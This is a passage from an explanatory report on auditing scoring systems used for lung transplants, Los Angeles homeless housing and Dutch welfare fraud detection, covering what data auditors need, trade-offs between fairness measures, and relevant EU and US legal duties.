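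Small groups can also produce false alarms. Among patients aged 12 to 17, the rate of deaths and removals rose by 43% in the score's first year, but the published intervals correspond to one death or removal in each year. In the six-month report, the share of lungs recovered from child donors that went unused had doubled from 5.4% to 10.9%, but over the full year it rose from 6.3% to 8.8%.

The Scientific Registry's representative pointed out that tracking deaths could also fail to detect the harm. Patients who wait longer may still get lungs but be much sicker by the time of surgery, as type O patients were in 2023. The plan counts transplants by urgency points, which could reveal such a shift sooner than counting deaths.

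Other changes may overlap with the new rule. OPTN has approved other measures to speed up lung offers, including better filters for offers that a hospital would refuse, and some had yet to take effect in late 2025. The agenda for the Board's meeting on 20 August 2026 also includes a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers (OPTN, 2026). If compliance improves after these changes begin, a before-and-after comparison won't show which change caused the improvement.

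A randomised comparison could separate them. Since the computer makes a new ranking for each donor, the OPTN could use the old distance curve for a random half of donors and the new one for the rest. The same scrutiny and other reforms would apply to both halves, so any difference in compliance or distance would come from the curve. The curve's effect on deaths would be harder to isolate, because every patient would appear in both kinds of ranking.

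In June 2026, a Board member asked for a dashboard showing out-of-sequence placement by organ, so the Board could judge the lung change. According to OPTN, HRSA replied that it was still building one. The August agenda lists no vote on the lung rule. The rule expires on 7 May 2027 unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it, so the Board will have at most a year of results when it decides.

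## What outside auditors can find and what access they need

The OPTN can audit the lung score closely because it holds the match runs and the transplant records. Outsiders have to ask for data, and what they can find depends on what they receive. Some see only an agency's decisions, while others obtain scores with data on race or age, a copy of the model, or results from a live trial.

### Decisions only

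Suppose an auditor knows that 10% of disabled applicants and 15% of other applicants got a flat. The gap might come from the score, from a shortage of accessible flats, from caseworkers who overrode the ranking, or from applicants who turned offers down. An auditor who sees only the decisions can't separate these causes or work out what the agency would have to give up to close the gap. The auditor could learn more by submitting invented cases, as in the paired-choice tests of language models, but few housing agencies would process invented applicants.

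A gap between groups' scores also may not show up in the decisions based on them. In Los Angeles, a 2018 report by the local homelessness agency found that Black people were slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing, compared with their share of homeless people. The Markup's news investigation *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) cites that report but also shows that Black people got lower priority scores than white people year after year. An auditor who saw only the housing figures would probably not have looked for a gap in the scores.

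Privacy law often keeps data on ethnicity from auditors. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* tests a way to audit without such data, using risk scores that the Dutch Executive Agency for Education gave to college students from 2012 to 2023. The audit covered more than 250,000 students and used an unsupervised tool, which looks for groups of similar people whom a system treats differently, without knowing anyone's ethnicity. The tool found a disparity that the researchers already knew about, between students with a non-European migration background and other students. Someone still has to work out who is in such a group and whether the difference is justified. The researchers worked with the agency, so they had better access than most outsiders would.

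### Scores and group data

For about a decade, Los Angeles ranked people for housing with a survey called the VI-SPDAT. A case manager asked about risks such as illness, drug use and violence, and gave one point for each, up to 16. People under 18 or over 59 got an additional point. People with higher totals got higher priority.

The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.’s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) explains how reporters obtained 158,509 assessments from 2016 to 2022 through a public records request. They left out families, because the file described only the head of each household, and analysed the remaining 139,931 assessments. The file included people's answers, so the reporters could recalculate the scores, and their totals matched the official ones 98.9% of the time. The table shows the share of each group with a score in the highest priority band, which starts at 12 for adults.

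| | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2016–2022 | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Adults, 2021 | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Young people, 2021 | 67% | 56% | 46% |

Among adults, the gaps narrowed only slightly when the reporters allowed for age, sex, veteran status, area and year. No single question explained the gaps. On every component, Black adults were less likely than white adults to get the point, and the largest difference was for drug and alcohol use (24% against 35%). The next three largest differences were eight, seven and seven percentage points. Together, these four differences lowered Black adults' average score by about a third of a point relative to white adults'.

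With answers this detailed, an auditor can change the weights and see how the racial gap changes, but needs data on what later happened to people to tell whether the new ranking would still find those in most danger. The gap may exist because Black people were in less danger on average, or because they were less willing to tell a stranger about drugs or the police. Researchers from two Los Angeles universities had data on who later went to jail, died or suffered another serious harm, and concluded that the survey was "not much more accurate than a random guess", according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024).

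The Markup also did not have enough data to check the agency's statement that the racial gap in scores did not carry over into housing placements. In the file, fewer than 9% of adults with a score of 11 were waiting to move into a home the agency had matched them to, compared with more than 33% of those with a score of 17. But the file gave only each person's latest status, so someone who got a flat in 2018 and was back on the street by 2022 would not appear as housed.

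Case managers could also push for a client whose score seemed too low, or inflate the score. One worker who matched people to homes told The Markup that some case managers were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". The file didn't record who had carried out each assessment, so the reporters couldn't look for such case managers.

After the investigation, the agency reduced the score's importance, so that anyone with a score of eight or more could get priority, depending on other factors. This may be fairer, but it makes this kind of audit less informative, because more of the decision rests on things the score doesn't record. By April 2026, a new 19-question survey had replaced the old one for adults, according to a notice for *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026).

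### The model itself

Rotterdam and Amsterdam built scores to allocate welfare inspectors' time. A high score can lead to demands for bank statements or an unannounced home visit, so a group is worse off if the system selects its members too often. The main trade-off is between finding incorrect claims and avoiding investigations of people who have done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. The model combined 315 facts about each person through 500 decision trees, so nobody could read its weights from a table. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the model file, according to its *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. The city refused to share the training data but accidentally included it in the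 source code of some charts.

With a working copy of the model, the journalists could change one fact about each person and keep everything else the same. They made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. People were 1.25 times as likely to score above the high-risk threshold when listed as female. Changing everyone's Dutch from strong to poor made them 2.2 times as likely to score above it.

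The same test can separate the effect of a trait from the effects of other facts correlated with it. Parents appeared in the high-risk group 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the figure was 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from other facts that are more common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. The effects of different traits also add up. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother's profile as a single Dutch man's.

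Auditors can't tell from a copy of the model whether it was right about these people. The journalists never got the records of who had broken the rules, so they couldn't compare error rates between groups or run a frontier test, which needs outcomes to judge any alternative rule. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks had found some violation, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to that rate, the model would have found violations among about 32% of the people it selected, and about two-thirds would have done nothing wrong.

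The journalists' audit covered one version of the model, but Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and only 70% of the variables in the 2017–2018 version were still there in 2020–2021. Government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them, according to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

### A live trial

When Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, it tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the unusual access its journalists had. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned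 only the totals for each group. The table shows results for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The first, second and fourth measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the third suggests the opposite. The city chose to equalise the second across groups, so that each would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

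The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labelled in the data as needing investigation. When these rates differ, no model that makes false accusations can equalise all four measures. If a model flags the same proportion of each group, and the same proportion of those flags are wrong, then it wrongly flags the same proportion of each group. But a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group needs no investigation, so each of those people would face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged. A more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that reducing one gap always widens another.

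To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Applicants with non-Western nationalities counted for less if their cases had needed investigation and for more if they hadn't, and the city did the reverse for Western nationalities. In tests on earlier applications, this almost removed the gap between the two groups. The change also made the model worse for full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The outside audit found this trade-off, which the city had missed because it had not checked for bias against parents.

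In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city stopped the pilot that November.

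Chance may explain some of the reversal. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in seven. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the probability would fall to about one in 30.

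The two accounts of the pilot disagree about whether a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says that one did, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. Without a comparison, an auditor can't tell whether the model caused a bias or the mix of applicants had changed. The city could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers and the rest to the model. It could also have investigated a random sample of unflagged applications to see whom each method missed.

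When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers, who in its earlier tests had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. A trial can show that a new system is unfair, but auditors can't tell whether it is better or worse than the old one unless the old one gets the same test.

Even with this access, the journalists couldn't tell how the model treats people with a combination of traits, such as migrant women, because the totals covered only one trait at a time. They also had to trust the city's figures, though they found no sign that anyone had altered them.

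### What a published cutoff lets an applicant check

If an agency publishes its cutoff score, a rejected applicant can check the decision without the model file. They compare their own score with the cutoff and can complain if theirs was higher. This is harder when the agency has several kinds of place, because more than one set of cutoffs can be correct for the same allocation.

*Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (Banerjee, Eichhorn and Kempe, 2023) studies this problem. Suppose an agency has one flat reserved for veterans and one open to anyone, and ranks people for each by score. It may offer a flat to someone only if every eligible person ranked above them for that flat has one of the two flats.

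| Applicant | Veteran | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale | no | 135 | open flat |
| Kerr | yes | 125 | veterans' flat |
| Tran | no | 118 | none |
| Moss | yes | 95 | none |

Any cutoff from 119 to 135 fits the result for the open flat, and any from 96 to 125 fits the result for the veterans' flat. Kerr's score is in the open flat's range, but Kerr already has a flat. Tran seems to have missed the open flat by one point if the agency publishes 119 as its cutoff, but by 17 if it publishes 135. The agency can avoid this ambiguity by publishing both the lowest score that won the open flat, 135, and the highest score among eligible applicants still without a flat, 118.

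There may also be several correct allocations that house different people. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly check whether every correct allocation includes a particular person. If every one does and that person has no flat, the agency made a mistake. Checking whether at least one correct allocation includes them is much harder (the researchers prove it is NP-hard), so an agency may struggle to tell a rejected applicant whether another correct allocation could have housed them.

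San Francisco publishes score cutoffs for each group, with a history of changes. From January 2026, adults generally need at least 123 for referral to permanent supportive housing, while veterans need only 90, according to San Francisco HSH's *San Francisco Coordinated Entry Prioritization Memo* (2026). The published ranges also reveal an odd gap for young people. Those with scores up to 90 now qualify for rapid rehousing, which offers temporary help with rent, and those with 123 or more qualify for permanent supportive housing. Those in between qualify for neither, although scores from 115 to 122 qualified for rapid rehousing before January. The memo says more rehousing places are coming, which explains why the city is admitting more young people but not why it excludes the middle group.

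A cutoff helps only people who know their own score and can act on it. Los Angeles told its case managers not to volunteer scores. In San Francisco, a case manager, clinician or service provider can ask for a review, but the applicant can't.

### Legal duties

The Los Angeles, Rotterdam and Amsterdam audits all began with public records requests, which can force an agency to hand over documents but don't require it to analyse anything. Newer laws require some analysis.

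The European Union's AI Act treats AI that controls access to essential services as high-risk. It requires the makers of such systems to manage risks, check their training data for bias, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the systems are. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

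Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties on risk, data and oversight haven't changed. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mainly bought time. The amendment did widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may help operators find gaps like the one for parents in Amsterdam, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to the data.

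The Act therefore covers both bias and accuracy, but it doesn't require an agency to report how much of one objective it gave up for another. The Act's preamble also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it probably doesn't cover a simple points table like the Los Angeles survey.

In the United States, federal housing rules from 2012 require local agencies to use a standard assessment that identifies the most severe cases. The rules set one objective, need, and don't require a statistical audit of bias, accuracy or trade-offs. Local politicians can ask for more. Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (December 2025) recommended asking officials about the rules on prioritising need and the causes of vacancies in supportive housing. Prioritising need may conflict with reducing vacancies if finding the neediest eligible person leaves a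 flat empty for longer.

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The audit divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For the young people in Los Angeles in 2021, the same calculation gives 46/67, or 0.69, for Black people compared with white people. The law covers only bias, so a tool that picked people at random would do well on its measure even though it couldn't predict who could do the job.

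### Records to keep

No law discussed here requires an operator to keep all the records that a trade-off audit needs, so keeping the full set is the operator's choice. Most of these records were missing in at least one of the three cities.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every score, with its date and the answers behind it | Recalculate the ranking, and see whose score changed on reassessment |
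| Weights, rating scales, model files and cutoffs, by version | Apply the rule that was in force on the day of a decision |
| Overrides, with the reason and who made them | Separate the score's effects from those of staff |
| Offers, refusals and eligibility limits | See whether people missed out or turned a place down |
| Later outcomes, including those of people refused | Estimate what the resource achieved and what other rules would have done |
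| Group data, stored separately | Compare results by race, sex, age and disability, alone and combined |

An audit of benefit depends on outcomes for the people an operator refuses, which are the outcomes the operator has the least reason to collect. Suppose that after a year, 80 of the 100 people just above a housing cutoff have a home, compared with 50 of the 100 just below it. The flats then probably raised the chance of being housed by about 30 percentage points for people near the cutoff. This comparison works only if the agency knows who was on each side and records its overrides, because staff may have moved the most promising applicants above the cutoff.

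The operator should also keep a frozen copy of the data behind each published result. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't recreate its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the corrected model differed from those in its bias report.
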